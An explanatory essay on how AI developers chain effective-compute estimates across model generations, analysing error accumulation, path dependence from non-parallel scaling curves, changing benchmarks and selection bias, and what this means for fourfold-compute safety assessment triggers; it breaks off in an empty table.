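So far each link has had its own random error, but neighbouring links share a model. M1, for example, ends the link from M0 and starts the link to M2. If the developer measures M1's loss once and uses that measurement in both links, any error in it enters the chain twice, with opposite signs.

To see this, fix one baseline curve and use it to convert every model's loss into effective compute. Let δ_i be the log error that model Mi's loss reading causes in its effective compute. A link is the effective compute of one model divided by that of its predecessor, so its log error is a difference:

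ε_1 = δ_1 − δ_0
ε_2 = δ_2 − δ_1
ε_3 = δ_3 − δ_2

δ_1 and δ_2 cancel in the sum, leaving δ_3 − δ_0. Only the errors in the readings of the first and last models remain, however long the chain is. If the loss reading for M1 is too high, M1 looks weaker than it is, so the link from M0 to M1 is too low and the link from M1 to M2 is too high by the same factor.

Statisticians describe this as negative covariance between neighbouring links. The general formula for the variance of a sum, which JCGM gives for any set of correlated measurements, is

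Var(ε_1 + … + ε_n) = Σ Var(ε_i) + 2 Σ Cov(ε_i, ε_j)

where the second sum runs over every pair of links. If only neighbouring links are related, each with standard deviation σ and with correlation ρ between neighbours, it becomes

Var(chain) = σ² · (n + 2(n − 1)ρ)

If every reading has the same variance s², each link has variance σ² = 2s², because it contains two readings. Neighbouring links have covariance −s², because they share a reading, with opposite signs. The correlation ρ is therefore −1/2, and the formula gives a variance of σ² for any n. With ρ = 0, the formula gives nσ², which is the square-root rule.

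The table gives the standard deviation of the chain's log error when each link has a standard deviation of 0.2.

| How the link errors are related | After five links | After ten links |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours share each reading and one curve (ρ = −0.5) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Half of each reading's error variance is shared (ρ = −0.25) | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| The same error in every link | 1.00 | 2.00 |

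The losses that Karypis and colleagues published can be used to check this on real models, although they did not do so themselves. At 217 million parameters, they trained RoPE with bases of 2,048, 10,000 and 500,000, and LeRoPE, each with the same three seeds. In that order, each recipe has a lower loss than the one before, and the four form a chain of three comparisons.

For any one seed, the three gaps in loss add up exactly to the gap between the ends of the chain. That total was 0.0129, 0.0137 and 0.0136 nats for the three seeds, or 10.5 to 11.1 per cent of compute on the RoPE curve. The total varies more if each link comes from a different seed, as it would if a team retrained the middle recipes for every new comparison. The six ways of assigning the three seeds to the three links give totals from 0.0090 to 0.0157 nats, or about 7 to 13 per cent of compute. This spread is roughly eight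 times as wide, although the runs and recipes are the same.

The recipe with a base of 10,000 accounts for much of the difference. With one seed, it was 0.0050 nats better than its predecessor and 0.0053 nats worse than its successor. With another seed, the gaps were 0.0084 and 0.0022 nats, so their sum changed only from 0.0103 to 0.0106. The cancellation is large, although three seeds are too few to estimate the correlation properly and these steps are tiny compared with a fourfold trigger.

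### When the cancellation fails

A developer loses the cancellation by measuring the middle model again. Scoring M1 on a new sample of text, averaging a different set of its checkpoints, or training a fresh copy from its recipe for the next ladder gives a second reading with a different error. If the two errors are unrelated, nothing cancels, and the chain's error again grows with the square root of the number of links. If the two readings share part of their error, as when the same trained model is scored on new text, the errors partly cancel, as in the second row of the table.

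Refitting the baseline curve also makes the cancellation incomplete, even when the loss reading stays the same. Suppose the link into M2 uses the RoPE fit with an irreducible loss of 0.3, and the link out of M2 uses the one with 1.0. If M2's loss reading is 0.01 nats too high, the error lowers the log of the first link by 0.099 and raises the log of the next by 0.110. Most of the error still cancels because the two curves have similar slopes.

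The larger problem is that the curves give different values for M2 itself. The largest LeRoPE model has an effective compute of 0.982 times its actual compute on one of these curves and 1.118 times on the other. A chain that switched from the first curve to the second at that model would drop by 12 per cent, even though no model or reading had changed. For curves with floors of 0.5 and 0.8, a difference that ordinary run-to-run noise could produce, the drop is about 5 per cent. A developer who refits the curve at every link adds an error of this kind each time.

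Developers change curves when they change baselines. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how the team tested each proposed change against a curve fitted to a ladder of baseline runs. Periodically the team bundled many changes, trained the next-largest tier of the ladder, and adopted a new baseline if the result confirmed the scaling projection. Changes measured against the same baseline share a curve, but a chain that includes a change of baseline has to move between curves fitted to different runs.

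Errors can still partly cancel when the baseline changes. If M2's recipe becomes the new baseline and the new curve passes exactly through M2's loss reading, a reading that is too high also makes the baseline too high. M3 then looks better against the new baseline by about as much as M2 looked worse against the old one. If a smooth curve is fitted to a whole ladder of runs instead, only part of M2's error carries into the baseline, and none does if the ladder leaves out M2's own run. Whether a chain with changing baselines behaves like the first or third row of the table therefore depends on details of the fitting that a developer may never have written down.

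### Five links and a fourfold trigger

In the example, M5 has five times the effective compute of M0, so a fourfold rule requires an assessment. The developer misses it if the estimate is below 4x, which happens when the log error is below ln(4/5), or about −0.223.

With a single estimate of the whole multiple and a log error of 0.2, the developer misses the assessment only if the estimate falls short by more than 1.12 standard deviations, which happens 13 per cent of the time. A chain of five independent links has a standard deviation of 0.447, so a shortfall of half a standard deviation is enough, and the miss rate is 31 per cent. If each link is also biased downwards by 5 per cent, the typical chain estimate is 5 × 0.774 = 3.87, which is already below the threshold, and the developer misses the assessment about 53 per cent of the time. Five links that share their readings and one exact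 curve have the same total error as the single estimate, so their miss rate is again 13 per cent.

The next table repeats the calculation for other true multiples, including one at which no assessment is due. The links are the same, each with a log error of 0.2.

| True multiple | Mistake | One estimate | Five independent links | Five links, each biased 5% low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | False alarm | 8% | 26% | 11% |
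| 5x | Miss | 13% | 31% | 53% |
| 6x | Miss | 2% | 18% | 37% |
| 8x | Miss | under 0.1% | 6% | 16% |

At 6x, where Anthropic's original buffer would have run out, the independent chain still misses nearly one time in five. The downward bias reduces false alarms but increases misses.

The miss rates depend heavily on the assumed link error. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.2, the independent chain would miss a true 5x about 16 per cent of the time, and if it were 0.05, about 2 per cent. If it were as small as the seed noise on the RoPE ladder, a chain of five unbiased links would almost never miss. Reducing random error doesn't correct a bias, though. With a 5 per cent downward bias and a link error of only 0.05, the miss rate rises to 62 per cent, because the typical estimate is still 3.87 and random error is less likely to lift it over the threshold.

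Developers also don't know their link error precisely. JCGM gives an approximate formula for the uncertainty of an estimated standard deviation, which is 24 per cent of its value with ten observations and 50 per cent with three, the number of seeds in the LeRoPE experiment. If a developer estimated a link error of 0.2 from three repeated comparisons, the true value could well be 0.1 or 0.3, and at 0.3 the five-link chain misses 37 per cent of the time. The miss-rate calculation also assumes normally distributed errors. This matters more for very small miss rates than for larger ones, because the very small ones come from the tail of the distribution.

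A wider error bar would not change any of these rates, because the rule compares only the best estimate with 4x. If the developer knows that its estimates are 5 per cent low, it can divide each by 0.95. This brings the miss rate back from 53 to about 31 per cent. JCGM recommends correcting for a known systematic effect in almost all cases, and advises against leaving it in and enlarging the stated uncertainty.

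### Misses and false alarms

How low a trigger should be depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake as well as on the miss rate. JCGM cautions that evaluating the uncertainty of a result should not be confused with assigning a safety limit.

A false alarm leads the developer to run an assessment that could have waited. This takes staff time and can also reduce safety, since Anthropic found that frequent testing made testing less thorough. But these downsides are limited, and the developer still gets a full set of results.

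The harm from missing the trigger depends on what the skipped assessment would have found. Fivefold growth isn't dangerous in itself, so a miss does no harm if M5 is nowhere near a dangerous level of capability. If M5 is over that level, the developer continues with safeguards meant for a weaker model. Under the policy that contained its 2024 trigger, Anthropic could deploy a model that was far enough from every capability threshold for ASL-2, the less strict of its two safeguard standards, to be appropriate. It could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold, if the stricter ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a follow-up assessment was done. If Anthropic determined that a model needed ASL-3 but couldn't implement it immediately, it promised to act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. Without an assessment, Anthropic wouldn't make that determination, so a miss would delay the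 interim measures as well as the safeguards.

After a false alarm, the accumulated error returns to zero because the developer has assessed the newest model and starts the next chain from it. After a miss, the errors that caused it remain in the product. If the developer in the example then trains M6, again at 1.38 times its predecessor, the true total is 6.9x. Across all possible chains of six independent, unbiased links, 13 per cent miss the assessment at M6. Among chains that had already missed the assessment at M5, about 42 per cent miss it again at M6. The developer cannot detect the miss from the estimate, because an estimate that is wrongly below the threshold looks the same as one that is correctly below it.

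## Why can a chain of exact comparisons still differ from a direct one?

Even when every link is exact, the chain equals the direct multiple only if successive baselines give the same compute ratio between two models. They do when their loss curves are the same shape on a logarithmic compute axis, with one shifted sideways from the other. If a new recipe gains more from extra compute than the old one did, its curve is steeper, and the two baselines give different ratios for the same two models. The total then depends on which models and baselines the chain passed through, which is known as path dependence.

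### The condition for an exact chain

The middle models cancel out of the chain if every link uses the same baseline curve, but not if developers adopt a better recipe and make it the baseline for the next link.

Let h_i(L) be the natural logarithm of the compute that baseline i needs to reach loss L, and let L_0 to L_n be the exact losses of models M0 to Mn on the same text. Link i runs from M(i−1) to Mi and uses baseline i:

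ln(link i) = h_i(L_i) − h_i(L_(i−1))

The direct comparison uses baseline 1, the recipe of the last assessed model, from end to end. Cutting it at every middle model changes nothing:

ln(direct) = h_1(L_n) − h_1(L_0) = Σ [h_1(L_i) − h_1(L_(i−1))]

Now write d_i(L) = h_1(L) − h_i(L). On a graph of loss against log compute, this is the horizontal distance between the two curves at loss L, and e^(d_i) is the factor by which baseline i saves compute there. Subtracting the logarithm of the chain from that of the direct multiple gives

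ln(direct) − ln(chain) = Σ [d_i(L_i) − d_i(L_(i−1))]

If the curves are parallel, each d_i is the same at every loss, so every bracket is zero and the chain matches the direct multiple. Conversely, if the chain matches the direct multiple for every pair of models in the range, the curves must be parallel. In a chain of two links, d_1 is zero by definition, so the difference is d_2(L_2) − d_2(L_1), which is zero for every pair only if d_2 is the same at every loss. The result extends to longer chains by adding one link at a time. The curves need to be parallel only over the losses that the links cover, and a particular chain can match without parallel curves if its brackets happen to cancel.

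Under the usual scaling law, two curves are parallel only if they share both the exponent α and the floor E. A recipe that lowers only A saves the same factor of compute at every scale, so a chain of exact comparisons between such recipes matches the direct one.

### An example without noise

The reducible loss is the part of the loss above the floor E. Suppose it is C^(−0.10) under an old recipe and C^(−0.12) under a new one, with the same floor for both. A developer trains M0 with the old recipe on 1 unit of compute, then M1 and M2 with the new recipe on 4 and 16 units.

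M1's reducible loss is 4^(−0.12). The old recipe needs 4^(0.12/0.10) = 4^1.2 = 5.28 units of compute to reach that loss, so the link from M0 to M1 is 5.28x. The new recipe then becomes the baseline. M2 uses the same recipe as M1 and four times the compute, so the link from M1 to M2 is exactly 4x, and the chain gives 5.28 × 4 = 21.1x. The old recipe would need 16^1.2 = 27.9 units to match M2, so the direct multiple is 27.9x.

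The two totals differ by a factor of 1.32, a log difference of 0.28. That is more than the error of 0.2 assumed for a whole noisy link in the previous section, and extra seeds or test tokens would not reduce it. The totals differ because the new recipe reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.32 at M1's scale and 1.74 at M2's, but the chain still uses the 1.32 from when the developer adopted the recipe.

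Changing only the middle model changes the chain, although M0 and M2 stay the same:

| Middle model M1 | Link from M0 to M1 | Link from M1 to M2 | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, 4 units | 4.00 | 6.96 | 27.9 |
| New recipe, 4 units | 5.28 | 4.00 | 21.1 |
| New recipe, 1 unit | 1.00 | 16.00 | 16.0 |

A direct comparison with the new recipe as its baseline also gives the total in the bottom row, because the two curves happen to meet at 1 unit. None of these totals contains a measurement error. They differ because 27.9 is measured in compute spent on the old recipe, 16 is measured in compute spent on the new one, and 21.1 is the product of a ratio in one unit and a ratio in the other. A policy therefore has to specify the unit. On the natural reading of Anthropic's 2024 footnote, the unit is compute spent on the old recipe, which gives 27.9.

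If both later models use the new recipe, the size of the gap follows from the exponents:

direct / chain = (C_2 / C_1)^(α_new/α_old − 1)

where C_1 and C_2 are the compute of M1 and M2. The gap keeps growing as the developer scales up. At 64 units the chain gives 84x and the direct comparison 147x. It can also matter at the scale of a fourfold trigger. If M1 had used 1.5 units and M2 3.3, the chain would give 3.6x, below the threshold, and the direct comparison 4.2x.

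If the new recipe's curve is steeper, the chained estimate is lower than a direct comparison with the old baseline would give, which delays assessments. If the curve is flatter, the chained estimate is too high, because it still includes the full original saving, which has since shrunk.

### How far real curves are from parallel

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured this for several recipes. They treat the saving from each improvement as a function of compute rather than a single multiplier. This saving is called the compute-equivalent gain and is the same quantity as e^(d_i) above.

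They compared the Transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained all the models on the web corpus C4 with the same tokenizer and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 nats from the losses and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

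The Transformer's advantage therefore depends on the loss at which it is measured. In the latest version of the paper, the LSTM needs 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times to reach 2.5. By the published fits, the LSTM would need close to 10^18 FLOP to reach the lower loss, probably several times the compute used to train the largest LSTM, so the 29x figure relies on some extrapolation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, quoted 6.3x and 26x from an earlier version for similar losses.

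Gundlach and colleagues then considered a series of Transformers trained on ever more compute, all with the same recipe. The recipe uses a mixture of experts, in which only a few of the model's many sub-networks process each token. They took its saving over an ordinary "dense" Transformer from the literature, as a constant 2x. Although the recipe never changes, the measured gain from better algorithms grows by about 63 per cent a year when the baseline is an LSTM, while it stays at 2x when the baseline is a dense Transformer.

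A chain of comparisons between these models, each using a Transformer baseline, would measure only the growth in compute. A direct comparison using an LSTM baseline would add a further 63 per cent a year, compounded, so after three years its estimate would be 4.3 times the chained one.

Another of their comparisons is closer to practice, since no developer would use an LSTM as its baseline today. They built a "Retro" Transformer by replacing four components of the modern one with early versions: the activation function, the normalisation, the position encoding and the learning-rate schedule. Its exponent was 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern version, so the two curves are nearly parallel.

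Differences in shape can come from something other than the exponent. A developer with more compute must divide it between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of it into the model, while the Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the two should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for the compute saved by switching to Chinchilla's rule, assuming that its scaling law is exactly true. The saving is about 1.5x for a Kaplan-style model trained on 10^17 FLOP, almost nothing at 10^18, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18x at 10^24. They caution that nobody knows which rule many past developers followed.

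For a fourfold trigger, the table uses these results to show how far apart two models are on the new baseline when they are four times apart on the old one.

| Old baseline | New baseline | A 4x step on the old baseline becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Invented recipe, exponent 0.10 | Invented recipe, exponent 0.12 | 3.2x |
| LSTM | Modern Transformer | 2.7x |
| Retro Transformer | Modern Transformer | 3.8x |
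| Kaplan-style, from 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Chinchilla-style | 2.5x |

The loss of 0.2x is well within the ordinary error of a single comparison for the kind of change that separates the Retro Transformer from the modern one. A change to the architecture or to the rule for allocating compute can move a model across the trigger.

These figures are much less certain at the scale of commercial models. Gundlach and colleagues extended lines fitted to tiny models by roughly five orders of magnitude, to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and estimated that at that scale all the improvements they considered together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360 relative to an LSTM. When they changed the gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25 per cent either way, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, this factor ranged from 485 to 35,860. Varying the assumed loss floor between 1.6 and 2.2 nats changed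 it much less.

They also warn that better settings could shrink the gap or change the exponents, since they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Epoch AI adds that the scale dependence might vary with scale, so curves that diverge at 10^17 FLOP may not keep diverging at the same rate. There is good evidence that the LSTM and Transformer curves are not parallel for small models, but only weak evidence of how far apart they are for large ones.

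### Separate gains don't multiply either

Gundlach and colleagues report a second mismatch that is easy to confuse with path dependence. They changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, measured how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and multiplied the gains together. The product, including the gain from switching from the LSTM to the Transformer, was 21.7x. A direct comparison of the complete modern recipe with the LSTM at the same loss gave a gain of only 7.9x.

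The two can differ because the components of a recipe interact. They suit one another, so removing one from a modern Transformer can do more harm than its absence did in an older model. The size of this effect is uncertain. The four changes that separate the Retro Transformer from the modern one should have given 3.55x together, but the fitted curves gave 1.33x and the individual training runs gave 2.7x.

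These 21.7x and 7.9x figures come from one loss level, so the shape of the curves plays no part in the mismatch. The separate tests all share one reference recipe, and their product is not a chain of successive models. A developer who folds each accepted change into the baseline before testing the next avoids the problem. Suppose the old recipe needs 100 units of compute to reach a given loss, and changes A and B each reduce that to 66.7 when tested alone but only to 62.5 when combined. Multiplying the separate gains gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25x. Testing A first and then B on top of it gives links of 1.5x and 1.07x, and their product is the true 1.6x. In symbols, if K_0, K_1 and K_2 are the compute needed before the changes, after A, and after both, then

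(K_0 / K_1) · (K_1 / K_2) = K_0 / K_2

whatever the interaction. This relies on measuring every link at the same loss. If the developer measures A on small models and B on larger ones, the shape of the curves matters again.

Data and model recipes interact in a similar way. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven open model recipes and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Six years of better data alone saved 12.0x compute, and six years of better model recipes alone saved 3.7x. The product of these savings is 44x, but improving both together saved about 15x, or 1.57x a year. Patel and Han nevertheless conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores. Both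 findings can be true, because effects that add in benchmark scores need not multiply in compute savings.

### Changing the yardstick between links

So far, every link has used the same test. If the test changes partway along the chain, the product of exact links can differ from the direct comparison, even when the baseline recipe stays the same. Let e_i(M) be the log effective compute of model M under the test and baseline used for link i. The chain is exact for any set of models only if switching tests changes e by the same amount for every model, which rarely happens.

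In an extreme case, Rathi and Radford (2026, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*) removed medical material from the training text, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained Transformers of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, the largest filtered model only matched an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. They saw no noticeable harm on multiple-choice questions about other subjects.

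Suppose three models, M0, M1 and M2, are trained on equal compute, and only M1 is trained with the filter. A developer compares M0 with M1 on non-medical questions and finds a multiple of about 1x, then compares M1 with M2 on medical text and finds about 7,000x. Multiplying the two results implies that M2 has about 7,000 times the effective compute of M0, though they are the same kind of model. If both comparisons used medical text, the multiples would be 1/7,000 and 7,000, and their product would correctly be 1x.

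Ordinary changes of benchmark have the same effect on a smaller scale. If a developer adopted the data-selection method described earlier while testing on the easier ARC questions (10.4x) and dropped it while testing on WinoGrande (1.8x), the chain would show a 5.8x gain even though the developer had returned to its starting point. A developer might have a good reason to change benchmarks, for example if its models have begun to answer nearly every question correctly. Rescoring the older models on the new benchmark restores a common test.

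Even the ranking of two recipes can depend on the test. Patel and Han found that the GPT-NeoX model recipe scored worse than the GPT-2 recipe on benchmarks at 10^19 FLOP but had a lower loss on held-out educational text. They suspect benchmark noise, since the GPT-NeoX recipe had scored better at every smaller scale.

A new tokenizer changes the unit in which developers measure loss. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, for a total loss of 2,600 nats. If one tokenizer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,000, the losses are 2.0 and 2.6 nats per token, though the models predict the text equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead of tokens removes this difference. Gundlach and colleagues used one tokenizer for all their models. They found a published estimate that an inefficient tokenizer can raise training costs by 68 per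 cent, but judged it too uncertain to include in their totals.

Changing the training data also changes the shape of the curve, sometimes so much that two curves cross. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and filtered them into five versions that kept between 2.1 and 50.4 per cent of the text. They trained models of various sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, repeating the text many times in the longer runs, and averaged the loss over three other collections of text. The unfiltered text gave the worst loss of the six when compute was low and the best when compute was highest. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports a similar reversal for models trained on pairs of images and text.

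A filter whose benefit fades with scale makes a chained estimate too high. If filtering saves 3x when the developer adopts it but only 1.5x by the time of the newest model, the chained estimate is twice the multiple from a direct comparison with the old baseline. The point where unfiltered text overtakes filtered text is probably far off for large web collections, because it depends on running short of text. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would overtake one standard filtered version at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate of current frontier runs. That projection is based on small models, the largest with 7 billion parameters.

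### Do most improvements depend on scale?

An improvement is scale-independent if it reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, and scale-dependent if that factor changes with scale. A chain is exact for scale-independent improvements, so it matters which kind is more common.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could account for, measured in logarithms, to two scale-dependent changes, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the Chinchilla rule. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the scale-dependent share may be even higher. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixtures of experts as a constant 2x saving over dense models, but Forethought cites two later studies in which the saving grew with compute. One found a 7x saving at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20. These estimates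 differ widely, so they support the direction of Forethought's argument better than any particular number. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought also notes that algorithmic gains from 2017 to 2025 come to 21,400x if compute grows as it did historically, but only 155x if it stays at 10^18 FLOP.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) had earlier drawn the same distinction between scale-dependent and scale-independent improvements in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They estimated from published translation results that the Transformer saved 20x to 50x in compute. On small models, three scale-independent changes together gave up to 3.5x. One of the three, FlashAttention, makes training faster without reducing the number of operations, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, so a measure of effective compute in FLOP should not count it. Josephson, a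 co-author of *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, put the scale-dependent share of historical gains at perhaps 99 per cent in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He acknowledges that the team classified improvements partly from the literature, without testing them at many scales.

The main alternative to scale dependence as an explanation for fast progress is better data. Epoch AI thinks both matter, but notes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily. Patel and Han's figures of 12.0x for data and 3.7x for models support this at small scale. However, Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for larger models. Better data could also change the slope of the curve, so the two explanations overlap.

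The researcher Tom Davidson has objected that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed as frontier-scale experiments have become rarer, and that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small ones. Josephson replies that the leading companies' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips, enough to show which improvements will work well at scale. If he is right, developers adopt many improvements because their savings grow with compute, and a chain undercounts such improvements.

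Much of the dispute concerns a period that no current chain would cover. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72 per cent of the logarithmic gain to the switch from LSTMs alone, and a developer comparing its recent models made that switch long ago. Smaller changes within the Transformer family can still depend on scale. A chain that used the saving that Chen and colleagues' altered Transformer showed at 10^18 FLOP would be about 10 per cent too low at 10^20 FLOP.

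## What happens when each accepted improvement becomes the next baseline?

Teams that build language models usually test one change at a time rather than estimating the gain between whole models. They keep the changes that help and test the next one against the improved recipe. Multiplying the accepted gains gives a chained estimate of the total gain. This estimate tends to be too high, because a change is more likely to be accepted if chance inflated its test result. A new run of the complete recipe can reveal the overestimate, but not which changes caused it.

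### How two developers do it

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a 2026 technical report, describes a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active, meaning that they process any given token. The team starts from a ladder of baseline models in which the number of layers fixes almost every other dimension, and every model on a ladder gets the same number of training tokens per active parameter. To test a change, the team trains modified models at several sizes and compares them with the baseline ladder's scaling law. Microsoft calls the result the efficiency gain, which is the same ratio as compute efficiency. Accepted changes go into the next baseline ladder, and the process repeats.

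The team also tries to measure every model the same way. It scores each one by loss on nearly forty text collections, with half the total weight on code, and uses one tokenizer and a fixed in-house reference model to put the scores on a common scale. But it still revises the collections, so a chain of estimates that spans several model generations may combine results from different versions of the test.

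*Beam Model Technical Report* describes a procedure at Reflection that is similar up to the point of acceptance. Its ladder consists of models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, below a target of 23 billion, and the team found little signal in models under half a billion. A change has to improve compute efficiency reliably across the tiers without making training unstable or hurting later evaluations. Reflection treats differences under 5 per cent as noise. The periodic bundles described earlier then have to pass a check against the scaling projection on the next-largest tier before they become the new baseline. Reflection applies the same standard to architecture, data and number formats.

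Neither company's account of its method gives the total gain of the final recipe over the first baseline, so outsiders can't compare the product of the accepted gains with a direct measurement. Reflection mentions no bundle that failed, and reports that the final pretrained model matched its predicted performance. This match is good evidence for the final scaling curve but little evidence that the earlier gains were measured accurately, because a recipe can scale as predicted even when those gains are overestimated.

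Microsoft AI reports a failed prediction from an earlier generation of models. It compared a training mixture that was about half code with one that had much more science and engineering text. At small scale, the science-heavy mixture did better on held-out science text, as intended. After checks at intermediate scale, the team trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture for about 20 trillion tokens. The science-heavy model led at first, but the other model overtook it midway through training and finished ahead on the same science text.

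Microsoft suspects that two high-quality but repetitive sources caused the reversal. They made up 11.8 per cent of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3 per cent of the other. A team that adopted the science-heavy mixture because of its small-scale score would have recorded a gain even though the large model got worse. Microsoft has since paid more attention to how mixtures scale, and it trains the finalists from its mixture search with about 2.8 times the compute used in the search. The best candidate no longer changed at that step. But 2.8 times is a small increase, and the earlier reversal appeared only in a very large run.

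The tests and the main run also differ in how long the models train. Microsoft runs most architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter and its main runs at 500 to 1,000, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to use afterwards. The final model was trained at about 865. One published architecture test used models of up to 2.6 billion active parameters. If it ran at the usual 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, the main run used roughly 800 to 1,500 times the compute of the test's largest model. The chain uses the gain measured at the test's scale, but the gain at the main run's scale will differ if the two architectures' loss curves aren't parallel.

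### Why accepted gains look bigger than they are

Suppose a team tests sixty changes that have no effect at all. Each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 in log compute, about the size of seed noise on the RoPE ladder, and the team keeps every change that measures above zero. About thirty pass. Their average measured gain is the mean of the positive half of a normal distribution:

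σ√(2/π) = 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016

Thirty accepted improvements with an average measured log gain of 0.016 add up to 0.48, and e^0.48 is about 1.6. The team has recorded a 1.6x gain, but its recipe is no better than the one it started with. Chance would change the total only a little, with about 95 per cent of such records showing a gain between 1.4x and 1.8x.

Statisticians call this selection bias. Like any bias that recurs in every link, it grows in proportion to the number of links. Each of the sixty tests is unbiased, but discarding the half with negative results biases the chained estimate.

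Genuine improvements are also overestimated on average. If a change truly saves 2 per cent, noise can make the measured saving smaller or larger, and the team records only the tests that the change passed. The table shows how the acceptance rule affects both kinds of change, with noise of 0.02 in every test.

| Rule for keeping a change | Worthless changes kept | Total claimed from 60 worthless changes | Real 2% gains kept | Average claim for a real 2% gain |
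|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures above zero | 50% | 1.61x | 84% | 2.6% |
| Measures above zero on each of four tiers | 6% | 1.06x | 50% | 2.6% |
| Measures above 5% | 0.7% | 1.02x | 7% | 6% |
| Measures above zero; a second test supplies the recorded gain | 50% | 1.00x | 84% | 2.0% |

The second row assumes that the errors at the four tiers are independent. A strict threshold like Reflection's keeps out nearly all the worthless changes, but it also rejects most small real gains, and its estimates of the small gains it accepts are about three times too large. The rule in the last row removes the bias because the team uses the first test to decide whether to adopt a change and records the result of a second test that played no part in the decision. This rule requires a second test for every adopted change and doesn't stop worthless changes from entering the recipe.

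Picking the best of several options tends to overstate the gain, as a threshold does. Reflection tried several schedules for repeating its better web text more often and chose the strongest, which was about 10 per cent more efficient than uniform sampling. With noise of 0.02, the luckiest of ten equally good schedules would look about 3 per cent better than average. Most of the 10 per cent is therefore probably real, but a gain of 2 or 3 per cent found this way could be mostly noise.

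The 1.6x depends on every test having fresh noise, as it does when the team trains a new baseline ladder after adopting a change. If the winning run becomes the next baseline instead, the next candidate has to beat a lucky run. After sixty worthless candidates, the baseline would be the luckiest of 61 runs, and the team would have accepted about four changes for a claimed total gain of about 5 per cent. The total stays small because the shared readings cancel, as before. Microsoft puts accepted changes into the next ladder's configuration, which suggests that it trains new runs and so gets fresh noise.

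When a fourfold increase in effective compute triggers an assessment, selection bias makes the developer test too early. For example, a true gain of 2.5x is estimated as 4.0x if it is inflated by a factor of 1.6. Testing early is safer than testing late, but a developer who knows that its list of improvements is inflated may guess at a discount, and too large a discount delays the assessment.

### What one run of the whole bundle can show

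A bundled validation run retests many changes at once. In the example, the thirty accepted changes have a predicted combined gain of 1.6x, but the fresh run shows none. The gap is 0.48 in log compute, or 24 times the noise of a single test. At the top of the RoPE ladder, the gap would be about 0.046 nats, while repeated runs there differed by at most 0.002. The check is more sensitive for larger bundles, because the false gain grows with every change while the noise of the one run stays the same. With five worthless changes the gap is about four standard deviations, and with one it is too small to detect.

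This assumes the projection comes from multiplying the accepted gains. Reflection doesn't explain how it computes its projection, and a natural alternative is to fit a curve to smaller models that already contain the whole bundle and extend it by one tier. The thirty worthless changes would pass that check, because the large run would perform as projected from the small ones. The 1.6x would stay in the records until someone compared the bundle's curve with the old baseline's.

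The next-largest tier also lies beyond the last point of the old ladder, where the baseline curve is least certain. Two curves that both fitted the RoPE ladder reasonably well differed by 0.18 over a fourfold step, as much as the combined apparent gain from eleven worthless changes. Also training the old recipe at the new size would resolve this uncertainty, but it would double the cost of the most expensive run in the procedure.

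If the check fails, the team still doesn't know which changes to drop. It could remove them one at a time, but each comparison has noise of 0.02, which is larger than the claimed effect of 0.016. Detecting an effect that small at two standard deviations takes about six repeats per change, or nearly two hundred comparisons for thirty changes. Chance may also not be the only cause of the failure, since changes that each work alone may overlap when combined, as Gundlach and colleagues found with the components of the Transformer.

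A pass is also ambiguous. Real gains that turned out larger at scale can offset false ones. A fresh run has new seeds but usually the same test text. If the team has spent a year keeping whatever lowered the loss on the same forty collections, some of the accepted changes will help on those collections and little else, and the bundled run will still confirm them. Finally, the bundle has been tested only at the next tier. Going from 6 billion to 23 billion active parameters, at the same number of tokens per parameter, still increases compute about fifteenfold.

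### Operations or seconds

Microsoft AI measures efficiency gain in both floating-point operations and training time. In one test it compared its chosen layout, which alternates mixture-of-experts layers with ordinary dense layers, with two layouts that have experts in every layer. The second includes a shared expert, a sub-network that processes every token. The figures are weighted averages over the text collections, with the alternating layout set to 1.00.

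| Layout | Efficiency gain by operations | Efficiency gain by time |
|---|---|---|
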